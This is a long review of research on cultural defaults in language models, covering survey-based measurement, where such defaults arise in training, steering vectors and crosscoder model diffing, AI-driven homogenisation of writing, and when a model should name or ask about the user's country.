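Khan and colleagues also used cultural prompting to make models answer as people from 15 countries. With a simple prompt, the models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other; with an optimised prompt, they were about twice as far. Khan and colleagues conclude that the models' answers were erratic and unlike human answers. But the human answers in GlobalOpinionQA are national totals, and averages of many people differ less than individual answers do. Even a real French person who picked one answer per question could be further from the French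 average than the German average is. A fairer test would compare the models with individual respondents, as Haslett and colleagues did.

Forcing a choice can also create an apparent preference. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another. It favoured some countries when the scale had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time when they added that option. Comparing the two formats isn't enough to tell whether the forced answers are noise or reflect a slight leaning that would matter if the model ever had to choose.

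### Better ways to ask

The simplest improvement is to use many versions of each prompt and report how much the results vary. Suppose a model's answer is v + d with the options in one order and v − d in the other, where d is the effect of order. Averaging the two answers gives v, which removes the effect. Averaging doesn't remove a preference for the middle of the scale. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' scores for different countries were very close together and mostly near the middle. If a model answers this way for every country, its best match will tend to be whichever country has middling scores.

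*Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared ways of using language models to simulate people's answers to American and German surveys. Reversing the order of written-out options had almost no effect on how well the simulated answers matched those of individual respondents (a regression coefficient of −0.03). The method of obtaining the answer mattered far more, with coefficients of about 1.3 to 1.6 for most methods relative to the baseline. The study measured accuracy rather than apparent nationality, but it suggests that researchers should vary the method of obtaining answers as well as the order of the options.

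Another approach is to let the model answer freely. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, used questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's survey and found stronger cultural alignment when they didn't force the models to pick an option. Someone then has to interpret the answers, though, and an automatic judge may have cultural defaults of its own. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, uses three judge models from American, Emirati and Chinese developers and counts an answer as authoritarian only if all three agree. This limits the influence of any one judge, but it will miss answers on which the judges disagree, which may be the ones where culture matters most. The judges could also share an American default, as the results for Chinese models suggest.

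Researchers can also give a model a task instead of asking its opinion. Lu and colleagues asked the models to choose an advertising slogan for an insurance company. GPT tended to recommend "Your family's future, your promise" when prompted in Chinese and "Your future, your peace of mind" when prompted in English. The task involves no direct question about values, and a company might follow the advice. But the language of the request is also a clue to who the likely customers are, so changing the slogan could be a sensible adaptation.

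Tests that give models a task can be as sensitive to format as surveys. Khan and colleagues asked models to compare cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist and collectivist versions of the same letter. The models' preferences changed when the researchers asked them for reasons or gave them a different role. The researchers call the change of role trivial, but only the prompt for the hiring manager role mentioned an organisation "focused on improvement and progress". That description could reasonably lead a model to prefer letters about long-term goals more strongly.

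### From survey answers to behaviour

If a model's answers are closest to those of Americans across several languages, formats and versions of the questions, researchers can say that it answers this survey more like Americans than like the other groups they compared, but not that it will give American advice on raising children or looking after elderly parents. Khan and colleagues found that even within one survey, one or two of Hofstede's dimensions poorly predicted how countries group on all six, in both the human data and the models' answers.

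*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) goes further and rejects simulated surveys as a way to assess cultural alignment. That seems too strong, because a large and stable gap between models and Chinese respondents still needs an explanation. But a model's stated answer can be a poor guide to its behavior. When Miao and colleagues asked models where a user was from, one model nearly always said the United States but mostly gave measurements in metric units.

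Researchers could test whether models' survey scores match the advice they give. They could give 20 or more models a survey of individualism and then, in separate conversations, ask for help with situations such as a job offer in a distant city or a disagreement with parents about a marriage. People from several countries, who didn't know the survey scores, would rate how much weight each response gave to personal goals and to family. If the models with higher individualism scores also gave more individualist advice, and the relationship held for new situations and prompt formats, the survey would be useful for predicting behaviour.

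## Where in training do defaults arise, and can they be found inside the model?

Cultural defaults seem to begin in pretraining, when a model learns from raw text. Instruction tuning can then strengthen or weaken them, or change their form. Researchers can partly undo a default by adjusting a model's internal activity. They can also find some national differences by comparing the insides of two models, without deciding beforehand what to look for, but this can't reveal a default that both models share. Nearly all of this work uses fairly small open models, because outside researchers can't see inside the commercial ones.

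### Why Arabic text can favour Western names

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that having more training data about the West only partly explains models' Western defaults. They collected 58,086 names of things such as people, places, dishes and sports clubs, each associated with Arab or Western culture, in both Arabic and English. Then they put Arab and Western names into the same passages and asked models to identify, for example, the dish the writer mentioned. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 was right.

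| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Authors | 92.6% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% |

The model handled Arab places and women's names much worse in Arabic than in English. Rarity explains some of the errors, since models did poorly on names that occur fewer than ten times in a large collection of Arabic web text. But they also did poorly on names that occur more than a million times, many of which are also ordinary words. The name of the dish *makloube*, for example, also means "flipped" in Arabic, whereas "lasagna" written in Arabic letters has no other meaning. Among frequently mentioned Arab places, the largest models identified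 barely 70% of those whose names have another meaning, while most models identified nearly 90% of the rest.

Other languages that use the Arabic script, such as Persian and Urdu, add to the confusion. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouezzane looks like the Persian word for "weight". How models split text into tokens also matters. A very common word usually gets a single token, which is the same whether the word means a dish or "flipped". Models did worst on these one-token names, and models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which have more such tokens, had the most trouble. Adding Arabic text and tokens may therefore not be enough to close the gap.

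These are mostly failures to recognise a name rather than cultural defaults, because the passage already contains the answer, but they can still produce what looks like a default. When Naous and Xu left a gap in a passage that only an Arab name would suit, models often gave a Western name a higher probability, and did so more often in Arabic than in English. A researcher who saw only the Arabic results might conclude that the models prefer Western culture, when part of the problem is that Arab names are harder to tell from other words.

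### How the text a model reads changes what it sees

Comparing models pretrained on different mixes of languages tests the effect of pretraining more directly. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, built vision-language models from two language models of the same size, Meta's Llama 2 and the Chinese model Baichuan 2. Both were pretrained on two trillion tokens, mostly English for Llama 2 and a balanced mix of English and Chinese for Baichuan 2. The researchers attached the same image encoder to both and trained them on the same captioned pictures.

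One of their tests asks which emotion a painting evokes, without specifying in whom. The researchers had answers from both English and Chinese speakers, so the test measures a cultural default. They divided a model's score against the English speakers' answers by its score against the Chinese speakers' answers. A ratio of 1 means the model matches both groups equally well. The table covers paintings that one group found pleasant and the other unpleasant.

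| Language model | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.45 | 2.47 |
| Baichuan 2 | 2.71 | 1.23 |

Baichuan 2, the model pretrained on more Chinese, was less Western even when it answered in English. Prompting in Chinese made both models less Western, but it had a larger effect on Baichuan 2. Training on captions in a second language did not have the same effect as pretraining on that language. When the researchers trained Baichuan 2 on a mixture of English and Chinese captions instead of English captions alone, its ratio for English prompts rose from 2.71 to 5.50.

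Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 come from different companies and surely differ in more than their language mix, so comparing them can't prove that Chinese text caused the difference in results. The study is also old for this field. But because the images and training method were the same for both models, it is good evidence that a default can begin before a model is trained on images.

### Does instruction tuning make models more American?

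Developers release some models in both base and instruction-tuned versions, so researchers can compare the two to see what tuning adds. Mor-Lan and colleagues ran LocQA, their test of questions that name no country, on about a dozen such pairs. A base model may continue a question instead of answering it, so they put three short-answer examples, such as the sum of 2 and 2, before each question. They gave the tuned models the same examples.

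In every model family, US bias was higher after tuning, while distortion between countries that share a language, such as Spain and Honduras, tended to fall. Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute both changes to the longer lists of answers that tuned models give. The increase in the number of answers correlated strongly with the rise in US bias (0.95). Its correlation with the fall in regional distortion was weaker and could be due to chance (0.47, p = 0.15).

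They conclude that tuned models use the United States as their standard point of comparison. The evidence doesn't establish this, because explicit comparisons with the United States were rare and the scoring ignored other foreign countries. Suppose a base model answers only for Japan when asked in Japanese, and its tuned version adds three countries chosen at random from ten well-known ones. The United States would appear in 30% of the tuned model's answers, and US bias would rise by up to 0.3, even though the other nine countries would appear just as often.

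The correlation of 0.95 may also be partly due to how the researchers counted answers. They included only those on LocQA's own list, which covers just one country for Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese. The judge's instructions suggest that the American answer counted too. If so, a model asked in Japanese could normally go from one answer to two only by adding the American one, so the two measures would have to rise together. LocQA shows that tuned models give more answers and that some of the added ones are American, but it can't show that tuning favors the United States in particular. Larger base models also had more US bias than smaller ones, so at least some of that bias arose before tuning.

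Better evidence comes from *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025), in which models couldn't list several answers. The study examined ways to make knowledge learned in one language available in others. One method trains a model on English questions and answers translated into other languages. Another rewards it for having similar internal activity when it reads a sentence and its translation. Sharing knowledge across languages is useful for facts that are the same everywhere, such as how much of the body is water, but it could do harm when the right answer depends on the place, such as the emergency phone number.

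Researchers applied three training methods to the base version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and also tried steering its internal activity towards English. They then asked multiple-choice questions in six languages, some about general knowledge and others about everyday local life, with the country's name removed. On average, every method raised accuracy on the general knowledge questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, and lowered it on the local questions, by up to 3.4 points.

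About 40% of the local questions included an option that would be right in Britain or the United States. During training, the models increasingly chose that option when asked in other languages. They had to pick one option, so longer lists can't explain the change. The training data probably contributed, since it came from 6,000 English questions and answers put through Google Translate. A Korean translation of advice written for Americans teaches a model American assumptions along with Korean wording. But ordinary training on these translations did less damage than methods that explicitly aligned the languages, so the translations can't be the whole cause.

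The effect of tuning varies by model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tests whether models follow a cultural norm or a user's personal preference when the two conflict. Tuning moved Llama and, slightly, Qwen towards the user's preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norm.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) follows one open model, Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, through each stage of training. It measures biases in general, not just cultural ones. The measured share of bias rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. A little over half of the base model's bias was of a kind that later stages barely changed. If cultural defaults behave similarly, some would be set in pretraining and others would grow at every later stage.

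Pretraining can also influence tuning indirectly. In reinforcement learning, developers often use a second language model, called a reward model, to score the answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built from Llama and Gemma and trained on the same human preferences. The two groups still favored different answers to prompts such as one asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. More preference data narrowed the gap, but some of it could remain even after a great deal of training. A default from one model's pretraining could therefore enter another model through the reward model's scores.

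### Steering a model towards another culture

If a model has learned a local fact but answers for another country, it may be possible to change the assumed country without changing the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues, who measured the gap between answers with and without a named country, tried this with Gemma 2. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its answers in some direction. The "read-in-reverse" direction that made a model read comics from the right was another example. The method works as follows:

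1. Take a question that names no country, such as which of two first names is more likely "here", and write a second version that begins "I live in Turkey".
2. Give the model both versions and record its internal activity at one layer, on the last token of the prompt.
3. Subtract the activity for the plain version from the activity for the Turkish one. Average the result over many questions, so that what is peculiar to each question mostly cancels out.
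4. Ask a new question without naming a country, and add this average at the same layer while the model writes its answer.

In symbols,

new activity = old activity + α × (average with country − average without country)

where α sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes the other way, and it made answers more American.

To find where in the model the country affects the answer, the researchers copied activity from one prompt into another, one layer at a time. Local answers appeared mainly when they copied activity at layers 23 to 30. These layers were the same whether the question's language implied the country or the prompt named it.

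The table shows what percentage of answers to two-option questions in each country's language were local. The last column shows how much of the gap between the first two kinds of prompt was closed by steering.

| Country | No country named | Country named | No country named, with steering | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
| France | 59.7% | 89.5% | 67.2% | 25% |
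| Russia | 55.1% | 85.8% | 74.4% | 63% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 91.3% | 70.1% | 40% |
| United States | 59.9% | 89.5% | 74.3% | 49% |

Without a named country, the model did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Steering closed a little under half of the gap on average. The model evidently had the knowledge, and a single vector at one layer was enough to bring out much of it.

A vector made only from questions about first names also worked for other subjects, raising the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%. This suggests that Gemma 2 has something like a separate setting for the country that affects its answers about both names and cities.

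There may be a general signal for "answer for the place where people speak this language". Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the vectors for every country except the one they were testing, and using this average closed between 14% and 46% of the gap. One option in that test was always American. The averaged vector also helped when the options came from several countries, which suggests that it does more than steer the model away from the American answer. They treat this as preliminary evidence, which seems right.

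Steering reduced variety less than naming the country did. The researchers asked for short stories and measured how similar they were to one another. Over five languages, the average similarity was 0.331 with no country named, 0.338 with steering and 0.372 with the country named. The increase from steering was less than a fifth of the increase from naming the country, and a judge model rated the steered stories as less stereotyped. But steering had a weaker effect on the questions. A fairer comparison would adjust α until steered stories were as local as those from prompts that named the country, and then compare their variety.

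Han and colleagues used the same technique to test whether training had erased local knowledge or only hidden it. Steering a tuned Gemma 3 towards local answers raised its accuracy on local questions from 46.9% to 48.1%. Steering worked best at layer 20 of 48 for general knowledge and at layer 28 for local answers, and steering for both at once improved both scores. However, steering did less for the models whose training had aligned the languages most strongly, and all the trained models still gave British and American answers more often than the base model did.

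They conclude that training permanently destroyed some cultural knowledge. That goes too far, because one vector may be a poor way to reach that knowledge. Naming the country in the question would be an easy check, since a correct answer would show that the knowledge is still there.

### Do multilingual models work in English?

Models might give American answers in Korean because they process Korean questions in English. Researchers have looked for this with the "logit lens", which converts the activity at an intermediate layer to words as if it were the final layer. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used it on sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Words that carry much of the meaning tended to appear first in English and then in the language of the sentence. Steering vectors calculated from English text also worked better than vectors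 from the language in use.

More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the measurement method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same internal activity. The plain logit lens found a lot of English. A version with a trained correction for each layer mostly found the language of the task, as did a third method, which compares the activity with what is typical for each language without converting it to words. The step that turns activity into words may itself favour English, in which case the logit lens would overstate how much English the model uses. None of the three methods can be checked against a known right answer.

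The signs of English were also weaker in models with more multilingual training. They were strong in Llama 2, weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in the Swiss model Apertus. Instruction tuning made little difference, although Bayazit and colleagues had expected it to increase the amount of English.

The middle of the network also retains information about which language a sentence is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, gave a small Llama model 400,000 sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French versions. They averaged the model's internal activity for each language and checked which average each sentence was nearest to. In the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of Spanish and Portuguese sentences were nearest to their own language's average. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

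The same study also found a small default toward Spanish over Portuguese. Native speakers agreed that 70 sentences, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"), could belong to either language, but from the fourth layer on, the model's activity was closer to Spanish.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, internal activity for widely used languages resembled activity for English more closely than activity for rarer languages did. But every comparison was with English, so the results don't show whether widely used languages are closer to English than to each other. French, for example, may be just as close to Spanish as to English, and all three may share a representation that isn't specific to any language.

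Even a model that uses English internally needn't make American assumptions. It could represent "emergency number" with the English phrase and still answer 112 for Italy. There is little evidence linking internal use of English to American assumptions. In the study of paintings, the internal activity of the model built on Llama 2 converted only to English words, even when it was writing Chinese, while Baichuan 2's converted to both English and Chinese. The Llama 2 model was also more Western, but two models are too few to establish a link.

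Han and colleagues provide a more direct test by changing the model's internal activity. Pushing a tuned Gemma 3 towards English lowered its accuracy on local questions by 0.45 points and raised its accuracy on general knowledge by 0.16 points. Both effects were in the expected direction but very small. Veselovsky and colleagues found that English prompts were not always the best source of vectors for steering a model towards a culture. Vectors made from English prompts worked better for Russia, while those made from local-language prompts worked better for Bangladesh and France and about as well for Turkey.

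### Looking for defaults that nobody has listed

All these methods require someone to think of a default first. Researchers can avoid this with "model diffing", in which they compare the internal activity of two models and look for anything present in one but missing from the other.

One tool for this is a crosscoder, an additional network that studies two models as they read the same text. It learns a large dictionary of "features", which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable topic or behaviour. From a few features at a time, it has to reconstruct the activity of both models. An ordinary crosscoder tends to find features that the models share, because those help with both reconstructions. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore set aside part of the dictionary for each model:

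activity in model A ≈ shared features + features only for A

activity in model B ≈ shared features + features only for B

A feature reserved for A can't help reconstruct B, so it can capture what is specific to A. An automatic system then describes each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly, and the researchers strengthen or weaken promising features to see how the answers change.

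One study compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters. One feature found only in Qwen was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up made it repeat the party's position, and turning it down made it answer more truthfully. Qwen also had narrower features for topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

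The researchers checked these features in several ways:

- They translated each feature into the other model's activity with a separately trained mapping. It didn't produce the same behaviour there, and every political feature got the highest possible score for exclusivity.
- They steered both models on 30 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers. The party feature had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama, and the American feature had the reverse pattern.
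- They used prompts about other countries. The models began to write about the Chinese Communist Party or America anyway, so the features weren't about propaganda or patriotism in general.
- They trained the crosscoder again from different random starting points. The party feature appeared in all three runs, and the American one in two.

The researchers also found a party feature in a DeepSeek model when they compared it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3, so this is a weaker replication than finding the feature in an unrelated model would be.

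The method doesn't require a hypothesis, but earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, and they picked out features whose descriptions sounded concerning. They had not expected a feature that makes GPT-OSS refuse requests that might involve copyright, so it is a better example of what the method can find without a hypothesis. Most features that belonged to only one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend the method as a first screening.

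A model can also have a cultural feature without having a matching default. Llama's ordinary answer was balanced, and turning the American feature down had no clear effect. Steering shows what a feature can do when forced, but not how much it contributes to ordinary answers. Qwen refuses by default, but its refusal concerns a subject that the prompt names. To find cultural defaults, researchers could record which features are active when a model describes a wedding and the prompt names no country. They could also compare a base model with its tuned version to see which features tuning adds, although Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble separating the two in early attempts.

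The biggest limit of comparing models is that it finds only their differences. *DiSCo* (2026) tested six models, including Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek V3.2 and a larger Llama, by having them choose among answers from 12 cultures with no information about the user. Together, the models chose the British answer 18.2% of the time and the American one 17.0%, compared with 8.3% for each culture in an even spread. All six had a concentrated default, whether their developers were American or Chinese. A crosscoder that compared Qwen with Llama would probably put such a default among the shared features, so someone looking only for differences would miss it.

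Adding more models helps only if they learned from different text. A model trained mainly on Arabic or Japanese would be a more useful comparison than another trained mostly on English, unless its developers tuned it on translated English answers. Researchers could also search the shared features for ones that are active for weddings in general and for American weddings but not for Indian or Japanese ones. They would still need to check their findings against people's answers, the only reference that doesn't come from another model trained on the same web pages.

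## When does a cultural default matter for alignment, and what should a model do about it?

A cultural default matters most when it makes an answer wrong for the user, the user is unlikely to notice, and the people or programs that check the model have the same default. Tax advice for the wrong country can meet all three conditions, while a picture with the boy on the left usually meets only the last. For most factual questions, the easiest remedy is for the model to say which country its answer covers. Questions about values are harder, because people disagree about the right answer and a model that adapts to a user's presumed culture may stereotype that user.

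### Five tests of importance

The table applies five questions to two cases. In one, an image model draws a boy pushing a girl and puts the boy on the left. In the other, a chatbot gives American tax rules to a Canadian who didn't name a country.

| Question | Boy on the left | American tax rules for a Canadian |
|---|---|---|
| Does the default make the answer wrong for the user? | No, the mirror image is equally right | Yes |
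| Can the user notice? | Yes, but has no reason to object | Only if the answer names the country or the user knows the rules |
| Does it carry a value judgement? | Hardly | Hardly |
| Does it recur across users and models? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the evaluators share it? | Probably, if they read from left to right | Probably, if they are American |

The two cases differ only in whether the answer is wrong and whether the user can tell. A default can therefore be widespread, and testers can miss it, without it doing much harm.

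Wang and Suresh cite a real instance of the tax case, a report from the 2026 tax season in which accountants corrected AI-generated guidance that had applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers. They also cite a guide to British employment disputes, which warns that general-purpose chatbots apply the wrong country's law and miss tribunal deadlines. These sources show that such mistakes happen but not how often, and Wang and Suresh's audit did not measure whether users notice or act on a wrong answer.

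For factual questions, the harm can be put roughly as

expected harm per answer = w × u × L

where w is the chance that the answer is wrong for this user, u is the chance that the user doesn't notice in time, and L is the cost of acting on it. For the boy on the left, w is zero, so it doesn't matter how many models do the same.

When w is not zero, a default that recurs across models makes a second opinion less useful. Suppose two models each apply the wrong country's rules to 20% of questions. If their mistakes were independent, a user who consulted both would get two wrong answers only 4% of the time. If they share a default, the figure could be close to 20%, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look more reliable.

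The tests apply to each particular use of a default, because a default that is harmless in one use can cause errors in another. The habit that puts the boy on the left is harmless there, but it also puts the 3 on the wrong side of a clock face. Similarly, a left-to-right page layout can lead an Arabic reader to read section 2 before section 1.

### How AI suggestions change people's writing

Some defaults matter because they gradually change what people write. The concern is homogenisation, where many users' work converges on one pattern. One email in a slightly foreign style does little damage, but millions could change what readers expect.

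*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote three short texts in English about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o in grey text, as in Gmail. The others wrote without help.

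The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for a festival, although the researchers hadn't told it to favour any culture. The suggestions adapted once a writer had typed enough Indian context.

With AI, the average cosine similarity between embeddings of Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The accuracy of a classifier that guessed each writer's country fell from 90.6% to 83.5%. On emails requesting leave, which contain no festivals or dishes, it fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the AI-assisted emails gave the classifier little it could use to identify the writer's country.

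Some of the changes are easy to see in the texts. An Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. One who wrote with AI described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". AI suggestions also added the phrase "rich flavors" to writing about biryani, which is more useful to readers who have never eaten it. But the suggestions had no clear effect on which topics people chose. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI (12.5%) and 5 of the 36 who wrote with it (13.9%).

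The evidence that writing became more alike is stronger than the evidence that it became more American. Texts also became more alike *within* each country, as they would if everyone moved towards a common AI style. To find the direction, Agarwal and colleagues compared texts by people using AI in one country with unaided texts from the other. AI made Indian writing more similar to unaided American writing (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations) and American writing more similar to unaided Indian writing (0.12). Both effects are small, and heavier use could explain part of the difference, since the Indians took 53% of their text from the AI's suggestions and the Americans took 42%.

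The very small p-values for similarity also overstate the certainty, because the researchers treated 2,784 pairs of texts as independent when they came from only 212 texts by 53 people. The claim that AI helped Americans more is even weaker. Indians finished 35% faster with AI and Americans 30% faster, and Americans gained more speed only when the gain was measured per accepted suggestion.

Another weakness of similarity scores is that they can rise with text length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) demonstrates this on six million Reddit comments. With one embedding model, keeping the first 150 words of a comment instead of the first 10 raised the average similarity by eight times as much as a previously reported "homogenisation" effect. Researchers can therefore mistake a change in length for a change in ideas. This probably doesn't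 undermine the Indian–American experiment, where the texts were of similar length. Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies, and among those that used commercial embeddings, such as OpenAI's, to compare groups at one time, they rated none as at risk of this error.

They also re-analysed 293 short stories from another experiment and found, with each of three embedding models, that writers who had received one AI-generated idea still produced more similar stories. The evidence from outside experiments is less secure. Answers on two technical question-and-answer sites appeared to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, but the jump was just as large when Liu and Shu replaced every answer with a random one of nearly the same length.

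### Indirect drafts for Americans, direct ones for Japanese

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI drafts shift writing only towards Western styles. The researchers asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to each write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. Participants wrote the first email unaided. For the other two, they could start from an AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other. The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words.

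| Participants | Change with the direct draft | Change with the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Without AI, Japanese participants used more of these markers. Each group's style changed far more when the draft's style differed from its own, and Americans changed their usual style at least as much as Japanese participants did. So the effect doesn't require a Western model and a non-Western user.

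Much of this follows from how little people edited. Depending on the group and the draft, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. If a person keeps a share r of a draft and writes the rest in their usual style, then

change in style = r × (style of draft − usual style)

With r near 0.9, the final email is almost as far from the person's usual style as the draft was, so a mismatched draft can produce the larger shift without being especially persuasive. People mostly don't rewrite a draft to sound like themselves, even when writing to their boss.

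The experiment doesn't show how often real drafts clash with a user's style, because Sakai and colleagues chose the pairs of drafts that differed most. When they prompted three current models in Japanese, all three wrote much more indirectly than in English, so a Japanese employee writing in Japanese may get a suitable draft by default. The researchers also analysed only people who had opened both AI drafts, which 97% of the Japanese participants did but only 64% of the Americans. Some of the Americans who declined said they wanted to write what they really felt.

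*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looks for traces of a writer's native language in English research abstracts. Abstracts written since language models arrived carry weaker traces than older ones. Having a model rewrite the abstracts weakened the traces further, by more than the difference between the two periods. The drop from rewriting is an upper bound on how far such narrowing could go, because in practice researchers use several models, and many use none or ask for help with only part of the text.

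Homogenisation could also reinforce itself. Recipients may start to expect the new style, as Sakai and colleagues suggest, and developers may train later models on text written in it. The writing experiments can't test either step, because they end when the participant submits the text.

### Moral advice that changes with the language

Suppose someone asks in English, and then in Chinese, whether it would be wrong to move their mother into a care home, and gets different advice. The answer should depend on where they live if they want to know what the neighbours will think, but it is hard to see why the language should matter if they want to know what would be right. A bilingual user might never discover that the advice differs by language, and an official website can't settle the question as it could one about tax.

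Dhingra reports earlier work in which models gave culturally different answers to the same question in different languages. Plum and colleagues summarise other studies in which models judged moral questions by Western standards by default, and often failed to adjust their advice even when they recognised that countries have different values. Both findings can be true if models' answers are mostly Western by default and changing the language shifts them only slightly. The survey results for Chinese and American models fit this explanation, since switching to the respondents' language brought the models' answers only slightly closer to the respondents' own.

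A model may misjudge behaviour even when told the local norm. Plum and colleagues describe NormAd, a test of about 2,600 short stories from 75 countries, in which models judge whether someone's behaviour is socially acceptable. Even with the relevant norm in the prompt, the best model, Mistral-7B, was right about 82% of the time, compared with about 95% for people. Models did worse on stories in which someone broke the norm, possibly because they tend to be agreeable in general. Mistral-7B is small and now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current systems. It would still be worth checking whether they show the same pattern of errors, because a user who asks whether a gift would offend needs the model to say yes if it would.

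A varying answer isn't always worse than a uniform one. Dhingra gives the example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The model should be consistent about dangerous doses and drug interactions, but it should offer a range of treatments. A similar split can apply to a question about an ageing parent who is ill. The facts about the illness don't depend on culture, while the options worth mentioning might include a care home, paid help at home or a move to a sibling's house.

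### When the evaluators share the default

Developers correct a model's behaviour largely by having people or other models rate its answers. A cultural default becomes a problem for alignment as well as quality when the raters share it, because they then can't penalise it.

Raters can also teach a model not to ask. If it answers the question about the 03/04/2026 meeting with "Do you mean 4 March or 3 April?", an American rater may find that needless. A mixed group of raters doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 70% of raters write the month first and 30% write the day first, and each approves only the weekday that fits their own convention. "Wednesday" gets 70% approval and "Friday" gets 30%. A model that learns to maximise approval will answer "Wednesday" every time, even if it used to give both answers. Dhingra describes the general problem, where training that averages over people with different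 preferences produces one policy for everyone.

Automated evaluators have their own defaults. Reward models built from Llama and from Gemma favoured different answers even after training on the same human preferences, so hiring a more varied group of raters may not remove everything a reward model inherited. Using automatic judges to audit defaults carries a similar risk, which is why Wang and Suresh had people label the answers.

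Human raters aren't a complete solution either, as the two annotators in *WildSEEK* agreed only weakly on which answers had an American bias. But disagreement between raters can be useful. A developer could show the same answers to people in several countries, without telling them which country the answers were based on, and look for answers that one group accepts and another rejects. Averaging the ratings would hide these differences.

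### Ask first, name the country, or just answer?

A model that doesn't know the user's country can ask, answer for one country and say so, list several, infer the country from cues, or answer without comment. Wang and Suresh recommend asking or giving a short warning about scope when a question depends on local institutions. If the model does answer for one country, they want it to say so at the beginning.

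Constant questions from a model are tiresome, and they can be especially hard on newcomers and students who don't yet know the official terms. Whether the model should ask therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be.

The trade-off can be worked through with invented numbers. Let p be the chance that the model has assumed the right country, and let answering one clarifying question cost the user 1 unit of effort. A user who notices that the answer is for the wrong country has to ask again, which also costs 1. An unnoticed mistake costs L. Then

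expected cost of just answering = (1 − p) × [u × L + (1 − u) × 1]

Naming the country adds a small penalty for the extra reading, say 0.1, but lowers u, the chance that the user misses the mistake. The table assumes that p is 0.7, that naming the country lowers u from 0.5 to 0.05, and that asking first always leads to the right answer.

| Cost of an unnoticed mistake | Just answer | Answer and name the country | Ask first |
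|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a recipe with a brand the user can't buy) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 20 (the wrong notice period for leaving a job) | 3.15 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 100 (a missed court deadline) | 15.15 | 1.89 | 1.00 |

With these numbers, just answering is best when a mistake does less than about 1.7 units of harm, and asking is best when it does more than about 41. In between, naming the country is best because it causes almost no inconvenience to 70% of users and tells the other 30% what to ask next. The exact thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but the order makes sense whenever people usually read and understand the warning.

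Naming the assumed country works less well when a model acts for the user. If an AI agent submits a tax form and only then names the country in its report, the user learns of a wrong assumption too late. Agents should therefore ask about the country more often than chatbots do, at least before a step that is hard to undo.

Listing several answers works when there are few possibilities and each answer is short. Recipes can give the oven temperature as "180 °C (356 °F)", which serves nearly everyone. Wang and Suresh point out that lists of tax rules soon become unreadable. Such lists may also leave out people from small countries.

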